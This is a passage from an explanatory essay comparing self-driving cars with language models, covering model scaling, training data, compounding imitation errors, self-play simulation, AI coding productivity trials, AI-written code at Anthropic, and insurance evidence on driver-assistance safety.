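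Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving, so the team also had the models drive a simulated car in 30-second scenes with other simulated road users. A model failed a scene if it crashed, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed fewer scenes. This counts against the shared-method argument, because driving models improve with scale as chatbots do, which they would not do if the method had stalled.

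For the same amount of training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving requires less stored knowledge than language, and that most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn the unusual moments. They conclude that models this small can respond quickly on a car's own computer. A small model can also partly make up for its size by generating many possible futures and combining them, but beyond a certain point a larger model makes better use of the same computation.

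If this holds for complete driving systems, the lack of room in the car matters less than it seems, and the shortage of useful examples matters more. But there are reasons for caution:

- The models received a tidy list of road users, lanes and traffic lights. A real car needs other networks to extract that list from its sensors, and they use computing power too.
- "Failure" included timid and pushy driving as well as crashes, so the result doesn't show how quickly serious crashes would become rarer.
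- The error seemed to be levelling off towards a floor. The engineers blame mainly the limited data, the overlap between examples and the simplified inputs, but they could not rule out that some of it is real unpredictability in traffic.

### Language models had room to grow

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had about 117 million adjustable numbers, almost the same as the largest model in Waymo's study. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. At one byte per number and 28 gigabytes a second, Hardware 3 would need more than 6 seconds just to read GPT-3 once, and would have to do so for each word. A car on a motorway would travel nearly 190 metres in that time.

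In a data centre, engineers can split a model across many chips, each reading its own part from its own memory. They can also process requests from many users together, so that one pass through the model's weights produces a word for each user, whereas a car's computer has only one user to serve. A delay of a few seconds is also harmless in a chatbot but can be dangerous in a car.

Language models face some of the same limits, but they have more room before they reach them. Musk called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint" for this kind of transformer in general, according to a forum transcript of his April answer in *Tesla autonomy struggles, little in sight in 2026*, and that applies in data centres too. A larger model needs more chips and electricity for every answer, so it costs more to run, and it is usually slower. People who talk to a model aloud will not wait long for a reply. But a company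 can decide how much money and delay each answer is worth, while a car has the same tenth of a second for every decision. Larger models also need more training text, which was still plentiful before 2020.

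## Training data for language models and for cars before 2020

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. The next month the driverless taxi company nuTonomy published the full version of nuScenes, a dataset of five and a half hours of driving that many other self-driving researchers later used.

### Billions of words and a few hours of road

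A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2's training text was 40 gigabytes, or about 8 billion tokens by the estimate in *BLiMP* (2019), a test of how well models know English grammar. Collecting it was cheap. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company gathered pages Reddit users had linked to and used other users' votes on the links to filter out poor pages.

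A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues described GPT-3's training data in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, then added books, English Wikipedia and a larger version of GPT-2's web pages, for a total of about 500 billion tokens. Wikipedia made up less than 1% of the total. They trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, using less than half of the filtered web text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports 22.9 billion tokens in 16.2 billion words of similar text. At that ratio, GPT-3 trained on about 210 billion words, which would take about 1,600 years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night.

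Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues made the dataset described in *nuScenes* (2019) by driving two small electric Renaults around Boston and Singapore. They picked 1,000 interesting scenes of 20 seconds each from 15 hours of recordings, for a total of 5.6 hours. At the cars' average speed of 16 km per hour, that is about 90 km of driving. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) introduced Waymo's public dataset, which was about the same size.

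| Training data | Size | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens | The next word of the text |
| GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens | The next word of the text |
| nuScenes | 5.6 hours | People, who drew 1.4 million 3D boxes |
| Waymo Open Dataset | 6.4 hours | People, who drew about 12 million 3D boxes |
| BDD100K, a video dataset | about 1,000 hours | People, who labelled 100,000 single frames |

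Hours of driving and tokens of text are hard to compare. Measured in bytes, the driving data is much larger than the table suggests, because nuScenes includes 1.4 million camera images along with radar and lidar. But neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical, and a model learns more from a new situation than from another picture of the same one. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes, while GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages.

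### Free answers in text and in driving

Self-supervised learning makes every word of a text a training example without human labelling, and the training task, predicting the next word, is unusually close to what people want from the finished product. To predict the next word after a French sentence and the phrase "in English, this means", a model has to translate. OpenAI pointed out that varied web text contains natural demonstrations of many tasks, and GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions, though not well, without training aimed at those tasks.

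Text has another advantage for learning about rare events, because people write about what surprises them. The news covers a lorry that spills its load on the road, but not an uneventful drive to work. Rare events are therefore overrepresented in text, whereas a car's log contains them only as often as they happen.

Recordings of driving also provide some answers without human labeling, such as where each pedestrian went next or how the driver steered. But they don't show which pixels belong to a cyclist, so people had to mark that by hand. If each of the 1.4 million boxes in nuScenes took an annotator only ten seconds, labeling its 5.6 hours of driving took nearly 4,000 hours.

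Labelling was expensive, but money could solve that. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke and colleagues (2021) argued that engineers with enough data, time and money could already train a car to perceive almost anything, and that the unsolved part was deciding what to do. They had an interest in saying this because they worked at Wayve, a British company whose strategy relied on a single learned driver modelled partly on GPT-3. But one of their examples, that a hand-made list of categories can fail on a pedestrian walking a bicycle, roughly describes how Uber's software failed in Tempe.

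Deciding what to do is also the part of driving where training data needs no labeling by hand, since every hour of human driving shows a human's decisions. The obvious plan was to train cars to copy those decisions.

### Sixty days of driving were not enough

Companies had far more driving data than the public datasets suggest. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) of Waymo trained a network on 30 million examples of expert driving. These amount to about 60 days of continuous driving, some 260 times as much as nuScenes.

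They also made the job easier. The network received a tidy map seen from above, with other road users as boxes, and it had to draw only the car's path for the next two seconds. Other software handled the perception and the steering. Pure copying worked for following a lane or stopping at a red light in simulation. Then the engineers tried harder cases, with 20 variations of each:

- With a parked car partly blocking a narrow street, the pure copier hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it.
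- When the car started a little off-centre and at the wrong angle before a bend, the pure copier never recovered.

The second failure is more revealing. Good drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so the logs contained almost no examples of returning to it. Once the network's small errors had moved the car somewhere the expert drivers never went, the network had no examples to copy.

The network also learned some wrong cues by copying. It could see the car's recent path, and in the logs a car that is slowing down near a stop sign goes on to stop. A network can learn to stop only when the car is already slowing, so it never begins to slow when it drives on its own. Bansal and colleagues hid the recent path in half of the examples to address this.

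Bansal and colleagues' main remedy was to add artificial driving mistakes to the training data. They took recorded drives, shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to where the expert had ended up. They also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road, and in some examples removed the goal of copying the expert. In simulated tests, the final network recovered from a bad starting position in all 20 variations. It hit a parked car in about 10% of the tests that included one, though some of those may have been impossible to pass. The network also drove a real car, but they acknowledged that it was not yet as good as conventional planning software.

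The ordinary test measures how closely a network's path matches the expert's on recorded drives. The network trained only to copy the expert scored better on this test than the final network, even though the final network drove far better. The test was therefore a misleading measure of progress.

### How errors compound

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell had worked out the general problem in 2010. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the result for a system that copies an expert, makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and has to act for *T* steps.

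1. If it could always get straight back on track, it would make about *T*ε mistakes.
2. But a mistake may put it in a situation the expert never met, where its training guarantees nothing. In the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, which is up to *T* more mistakes.
3. About *T*ε first mistakes, each costing up to *T* steps, give a bound of *T* × *T*ε:

expected extra mistakes ≤ T²ε

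If a car makes ten decisions a second and errs once in a million decisions on familiar ground, the bound is 0.36 mistakes in one minute (*T* = 600) and 36 in ten minutes. Driving ten times as long raises the bound a hundredfold. If the car recovered immediately from each mistake, the ten-minute bound would be 0.006.

The bound is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that some problems reach it, but driving usually doesn't, because a car half a metre off-centre can steer back if it has learned how. This is why training on Bansal's synthetic mistakes helped so much.

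Ross and colleagues proposed a different solution, called DAgger. The copying model drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and engineers add those answers to the training data and repeat. Where mistakes are recoverable, errors then grow in proportion to *T*, the number of steps, instead of *T*². They tested DAgger on two video games, one of them a racing game. Using it on a public street requires someone to sit in the car while a half-trained model makes mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, asking the expert does no better than plain copying.

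The bound is not specific to cars. A language model also continues from its own earlier output, and Ross and colleagues cite a text-like prediction problem in which errors grow in the same way. *T* is small for a chatbot's short answer but much larger for software that acts unchecked for hours.

### Was a lack of data the cause?

More driving logs help models that learn by copying human drivers. Waymo's later forecasting models learned from 447,000 hours of driving, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet, and the larger ones failed less often in simulation. These results suggest that the flaws of copying shrink with more data, though they may not go away. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) say in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that these flaws "do not disappear merely from collecting more data".

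Tesla is the better test of how much the volume of data matters. By 2019 it had sold hundreds of thousands of cars with cameras. If 100,000 of them drove for an hour a day, they would produce about 70 times as much driving every day as ChauffeurNet's whole training set contained. No fleet could upload all of that, but Tesla's engineers could choose which clips to collect. Waymo still reached driverless operation first, with a far smaller fleet. Tesla's cheaper computers and lack of lidar complicate the comparison, but its main problem was probably not too few miles.

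Everyone working on self-driving cars lacked data on what happens after a driving mistake and how to recover from it. Safe human drivers produce very little of this data, no matter how many of them a company records.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

A program can make mistakes in a simulator at no risk. In self-play, a program learns by acting alongside copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at chess and Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied self-play to driving, using a simulator called Gigaflow.

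Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It has 6 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by the standards of language models. The network earns rewards for reaching a destination and loses them for collisions, red lights, poor lane-keeping and harsh braking. Gigaflow varies the weight of each reward at random, so some simulated drivers are cautious, others run lights, and a few go the wrong way down the road. When the network controls one road user, it isn't given the others' reward weights, so it has to learn to cope with all of these behaviours. Training also skips up to 80% of the experience as too uneventful to learn from, which keeps common situations from crowding out rare ones.

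The network covered 1.6 billion km in training, almost four times the distance Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. Training took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' program, trained without human driving data, beat the best earlier programs on three standard tests, two of which use scenes from real recorded traffic. In one of those two, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because the simulated traffic swerved into the car or because the scene began with a collision already under way. They were assessing their own program, but they published videos of the collisions.

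In longer simulated drives, the network went more than 3 million km between incidents, while American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km. The comparison isn't fair, because the same network, with its settings turned towards safety, controlled everyone else on the simulated road. The simulator also supplied each vehicle's position, so the network didn't have to recognise anything from a camera. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they can't yet make claims about real roads.

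Later work has begun to fill the gap, with mixed results:

- *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) is an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow with open software, with the aim of eventually driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models did not match the original.
- *SPACeR* (2025) identifies a problem with learning only from copies of oneself, which is that the network may settle on habits that human drivers don't expect.
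- A little human data can help with that. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), networks that practised on only 100 maps crashed in 35% of simulated tests, and adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 22%. Practising on 50,000 maps with no human data cut it to under 8%. Variety of roads mattered much more than human examples.
- Rowe and colleagues tackled the cameras. They trained a teacher by self-play, used a version of DAgger to pass its skill to a network that saw only simple rendered images, and then adapted that network to real camera pictures. On a realistic simulator it scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. Both completed only about half of the route on average, on a test with many deliberately nasty scenes.

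Self-play weakens the idea that self-driving progressed slowly because there weren't enough recordings of people driving. A fast simulator and a good scoring rule seem to replace most of those recordings for the planning half of the job. But the simulator has to be accurate, and simulated pedestrians are based on guesses about how real ones behave. Mathematics avoids this problem because a proof checker is exactly right about what counts as a proof.

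### Borrowing from the web

Engineers have also used the internet's data in cars, through vision-language models. Developers usually train these networks, which handle both pictures and text, on material from the web before adapting them to a particular job. The web has plenty of captioned photographs of flooded roads and overturned lorries, so training on it gives a model some information about things a fleet seldom films. *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, a forum post that reproduces parts of a Waymo blog entry, describes a system with one part that combines camera, lidar and radar signals for quick reactions, and another that uses a vision-language model for scenes that take more interpretation.

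Waymo also trains its software in worlds that another AI model generates. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that this could speed up the company's expansion if the generated data matches reality, and that some experts doubt it does.

Before 2020 a car company could not simply have done the same, because the large pretrained models did not exist. Few of them would have fitted in a car anyway, as the memory limits of Tesla's chip show. Language models benefited from web data several years earlier because the web is made largely of language.

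### Twenty hours or sixteen years?

In June 2026 the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, like LeCun, compared self-driving cars to a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* he argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, while its sample efficiency, the amount it learns from each example, has perhaps hardly changed. Even if we count the teenager's 16 years of life as training, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

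Patel's range fits self-play, and perhaps all the driving Tesla's fleet has ever done, better than it fits Waymo's published models. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Waymo's 447,000 hours are only five times that, though Waymo used them to train only the forecasting part of a driving system. Gigaflow's 9,500 simulated years of self-play come to about 83 million hours, about 900 times the teenager's total.

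He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while the newest models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. Even GPT-3 trained on 1,500 times as many tokens as a person takes in. Language models learn very inefficiently, but they still improved because the text they needed already existed. Poor sample efficiency is therefore not enough by itself to hold a field back.

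Patel argues that evolution can't have pretrained us the way engineers pretrain a model, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes and a large model takes up terabytes. He also argues that how much we see and hear can't explain human intelligence, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent.

The third objection is that brains are simply bigger than today's models, and bigger models need less data. Patel uses the Chinchilla formula, in which a language model's avoidable loss is the sum of two terms:

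A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget optimally, the first term is about 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the second. In an infinitely large model the first term would vanish, so the second could grow by a factor of 1.82 without any loss of quality. *D* could then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far short of the thousands or millions he needs to explain. The arithmetic is right, but it extrapolates far beyond the ordinary models used to fit the formula.

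An essay on the forum LessWrong makes the opposite case, building on the objection that the 20 hours leave out the rest of the teenager's life. It describes people as only "fine-tuned on driving" after two decades of general learning, so their efficiency comes much more from what they already know than from how they learn. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, challenged the essay in the comments.

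Byrnes accepts that the raw comparison is unfair but thinks it still points to something missing. He says nobody can take a known general-purpose learning program, give it 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours in a car, and get a human-level driver. He argues that anyone who could would have done so, since it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that some ideas are missing, but that the resulting program would also be too big for a car's computer. The author gave a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-learning program could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

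GPT-3's results give some support to the pretraining side. Brown and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions without any further training. It answered 64% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68% with one, and 71% with up to a few dozen, which beat systems built for the task. A model with broad experience can pick up a task quickly, at least when the task resembles what it has read. Patel replies that new skills remain expensive even for pretrained models, and that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each one.

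If Patel is right, progress in any field depends on whether companies can collect or generate huge numbers of examples. Common office tasks then look easy to automate, since a company can train a model once, very inefficiently, and spread the cost over billions of uses. Work that constantly involves new problems looks harder, and Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. Driving would be a good guide to progress in fields where each example is slow or dangerous to collect.

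If the LessWrong essay is right, self-driving progressed slowly largely because cars had to learn from scratch on small computers, and a field that can use a large pretrained model should need far fewer examples of its own. A useful test would be to measure how many hours of driving such a model needs to match a car trained on data from a whole fleet.

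## GitHub Copilot, driver assistance and the value of a system that is only partly right

Better models need more data, chips and staff, all of which cost money. Language models began to bring in that money while they still made frequent mistakes, partly because programmers would pay for code that was often wrong. Carmakers also sold partly automated driving, but it saves drivers far less effort than coding tools save programmers, because checking the system takes so much effort itself.

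### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. An AI drafts it, the programmer spends 15 minutes checking the draft, and 30% of drafts are so poor that the programmer discards them and does the job by hand. The expected cost of using the AI is

15 + 0.3 × 60 = 33 minutes

This saves 27 minutes per task, although the AI fails almost a third of the time. If *T* is the time by hand, *c* the time to check a draft and *f* the share of drafts discarded, the AI saves time whenever *c* + *fT* < *T*, or

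f < 1 − c/T

With these numbers the limit is 75%, so the tool pays for itself until three drafts in four are useless.

On a 30-minute drive in a car that steers itself but needs a human to watch the road throughout, checking takes as long as the drive. So *c* = *T*, and *f* would have to be below zero for the driver to save time. Greater accuracy saves the driver no time until the car is good enough that nobody has to watch.

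| Share of attempts that fail | Saved on the 60-minute coding task | Saved on the 30-minute drive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −9 minutes | 0 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 30% | 27 | 0 |
| 10% | 39 | 0 |
| 1% | 44 | 0 |
| So few that nobody checks | 60 | 30 minutes |

Checking suggested code takes little effort because the code does nothing until somebody runs it. The programmer can skim the easy parts, run automatic tests, and go back to the previous version if something breaks. A car's mistake can become a crash within a second or two, so the driver has to watch constantly. Some office work is closer to driving because everything has to be checked. A radiologist who has to read every scan in full saves little time, however well a program has read it first.

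The formula leaves out mistakes that the checker misses. If 2% of tasks end with a hidden bug that takes ten hours to repair, that adds 12 minutes to the average task and cuts the saving from 27 minutes to 15. At 4.5%, the saving disappears. People also write hidden bugs, so these percentages should include only the extra bugs that come from using the AI.

### Two trials with opposite results

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, sells Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types. Shortly before Copilot's general release in 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them chosen at random, and asked all 95 to write a simple web server (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Pay rose with speed, from $20 for the slowest to $160 for anyone who finished within half an hour.

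Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 56% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The design also favoured Copilot because the task was small and self-contained, and twelve automatic tests showed the programmers when they were done, so checking took almost no effort. Peng and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the code.

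METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a harder test in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude models from Anthropic.

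The developers in METR's study expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterward they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The economists and machine-learning experts METR consulted had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If that meant redoing 56% of tasks by hand, the formula with a 15-minute check would still predict a saving of about 11 minutes an hour. A 19% loss would require about 38 minutes of prompting, waiting, checking and fixing. But screen recordings showed that the developers spent only 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, so checking alone doesn't explain the loss.

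Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes. The developers knew their code so well that they had little to gain, and the AI did not know the projects' unwritten conventions. Overconfidence probably led the developers to use AI where it didn't help. The researchers warned that AI might have the opposite effect on a small new project or in unfamiliar code, and the web server in Peng's study was a small new project.

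### Why METR couldn't repeat its trial

METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025, by which time many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Another problem was that one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several AI agents at once found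 it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The reanalysis can't include tasks the developers never submitted.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large (METR, 2026). Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly the developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

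The 2025 trial is good evidence about the tools of early 2025 but not about today's. Its more useful lesson is that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which is a reason to be careful with every self-reported figure since.

### AI's share of code in late 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the share above 80% in May 2026. By September it was over 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's filing for its stock-market listing.

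Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the share of merged code was closer to 50% at the time, and that 90% was plausible only if it included throwaway scripts. The May figure counts only merged lines, so that objection does not apply to it.

Merged code per engineer has risen even faster, to 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45 times in the third. Lines of code are a bad measure of useful work, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that an eightfold increase implies researchers got more than twice as much done, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with him.

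An engineer who merges 45 times as much code in the same working day has about 80 seconds to check what would have been an hour's worth of code in 2024. Nobody reads code carefully at that speed, so people must be checking much of it in some other way or not at all. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company tested the reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, which makes it useful even though it would have missed most of them.

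Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as the formula predicts. Even if the AI never failed, the 60-minute task would still take 15 minutes, so without faster checking a programmer could work at most four times as fast.

Anthropic's success rates also show that a coding tool can fail often and still be worth using. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, as judged by a Claude model, up from about 26% six months earlier. The earlier rate means it failed about three times in four, which is right at the limit in the worked example. Anthropic's engineers used it anyway, and used it more as it improved.

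### Does driver assistance prevent crashes?

Even if a supervised drive saves no time, driver assistance could be valuable by making the drive safer. The best evidence on safety, from American insurers, is discouraging.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, compared insurance claims for cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further benefit. In BMWs and Minis, emergency braking cut these claims by 13%. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but BMW's Level 2 system brought no further statistically significant reduction.

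Claims data include many low-speed bumps in places where nobody uses driver assistance, which could hide a real benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked only at police-reported crashes, in 17 states, of the kinds that these systems might prevent. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist seemed at first to help. Rogues equipped with it had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without any crash-avoidance features, while Rogues with only emergency braking and warnings had 49% fewer.

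But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where ProPILOT Assist does little and drivers seldom switch it on. The gap was widest in the dark, and Cicchino found that cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. She concluded that factors other than the automation, probably including the headlights, explained the difference. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

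IIHS (2024) described partial automation as a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats. The cars in these studies were five to eleven years old, so newer systems may do better, and nobody could tell whether a system was on when a car crashed. But IIHS has found large benefits from Waymo's driverless cars and from emergency braking, which suggests its methods can detect a benefit when there is one.

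Emergency braking is also only partly right, but it is useful because the human drives and the machine watches for mistakes, rather than the other way round. The machine can do this for thousands of hours without its attention lapsing. If it misses an emergency, the driver is usually no worse off than in a car without it. Anthropic's automated code reviewer works on the same principle when it checks code that a person wrote.

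In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a nearly three-year investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 reported crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and it described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked.

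The investigation found that people misuse Autopilot, sometimes fatally, but it can't establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because NHTSA had no comparable figures for crashes per mile with the system on and off. Better reporting would help. In *On vehicle automation, federal regulators have some catching up to do*, Kidd (2024) complains that companies had blacked out more than 80% of the crash descriptions for partly automated vehicles as confidential business information.

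### The handover problem

The people who built Google's self-driving cars expected the misuse because they had seen it in a trial. Around 2013, Google lent employees prototypes that could drive themselves on freeways, on condition that the employees paid attention and stayed ready to take over. Cameras in the cars recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that the footage was "pretty scary" and that people who have lost track of the traffic find it hard to take over.

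Google's team dropped the product and decided to build only cars that never need a human driver. In a 2015 talk, Urmson said that trying to improve driver assistance until it becomes self-driving was like practising jumping in the hope of learning to fly.

Drivers outside Google have reported similar behavior. Regular users of partially automated systems from General Motors, Nissan and Tesla told IIHS that they were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving themselves, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*.

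Better software doesn't automatically reduce crashes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 miles and an alert driver fails to catch one in 100 of them. That produces a crash every 100,000 miles. The company then improves the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake only once in 10,000 miles. The driver now goes most of a year between mistakes, relaxes, and misses one in ten, so the car still crashes every 100,000 miles.

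Carmakers can design these systems to keep drivers more engaged. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* contrasts the Ford and Nissan systems, which stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, with GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot, which stop centring the car when the driver does so. Drivers have more reason to keep steering if they can do it without switching the system off. But when IIHS first rated the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive, it found them too weak, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*.

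Code reviewers get complacent too, and a programmer who has accepted fifty good suggestions probably reads the next one less carefully. But with code, a test, a second reviewer or a trial release to a few users can still catch the mistake hours or days later.

### Why people buy it anyway

The time-saving model must be incomplete, because driver assistance sells. In 2023 more than half of new car models in the United States offered it as standard or as an option. Tesla owners have paid thousands of dollars for the company's software.

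Drivers who buy these systems are partly buying comfort. General Motors told Claims Journal that Super Cruise was meant to enhance the driving experience and was not a safety feature (*Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). Watching the road for an hour may well be less tiring than steering for an hour. Programmers value this too. Some developers in METR's 2025 trial said that working with AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor although it had made them slower. Tesla's customers were also paying for a promise that their cars would one day need no supervision, so its sales overstate the value of the supervised product alone.

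The other half of the contrast also needs qualifying, because unsupervised code can do serious harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that had passed its automatic checks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. No AI was to blame, but an AI that releases code without human review could do the same. Programmers can easily undo a mistake only before the code is released.

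Milder problems are already common. O'Reilly reports that the success rate of software builds, the automatic process that assembles and tests a program, has fallen to 70.8%, a five-year low. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* cites research by DORA, a Google programme that studies software teams, which links AI adoption to both faster delivery and less stable software. A failed build means that a mistake was caught, so the lower success rate partly shows that the checks are working. The instability is more worrying because it means that mistakes reached users.

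An assistant whose work a person reads line by line is therefore much safer than an agent that works alone for hours, and the case for early adoption fully applies only to the assistant.

### Who pays for the next version

A product that is useful at 70% accuracy brings in money that can fund the work of reaching 80%. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), though not all of that comes from programmers. The company also uses its product to make the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals if it can't get its models to build their successors.

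Users also produce feedback. A programmer keeps, edits or deletes a suggestion, and the tests then pass or fail. Where customers allow it, a company can use this feedback to learn what its model gets wrong. Tests are useful even without customers, because a company can have a model attempt thousands of programming problems overnight and train it on the attempts that pass.

Tesla had a version of both benefits. Buyers paid for the software years in advance, and each time a driver took over, the company could record what a human did in a situation that the software's driving had led to. Customers provided this data, which is close to what DAgger requires, free of charge.

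Even rare mistakes would turn up often in a fleet that size. If a million cars each drove 30 miles a day on the software, and drivers had to correct a mistake once every million miles, Tesla would record 30 corrections a day. These would be hard to recognise because drivers also take over when the car is too slow or when they want a different parking space. Even a justified takeover prevents Tesla from seeing what the car would have done next. A programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it to check, but a Tesla driver can't let the car carry on to see whether it hits a cyclist.

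The supervised fleet probably sped up Tesla's progress, but it helped much less with the last few nines of reliability. This is because drivers make supervised driving tolerable by stepping in when the car makes a mistake, which also makes it hard to tell how safe the car would be without them.

Alphabet's continued funding let Waymo get ahead of Tesla without selling a driver-assistance product. Cruise also had a rich owner, General Motors, but GM gave up before the robotaxis could cover their costs.

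## Mathematics and household robots as a test of Moravec's paradox

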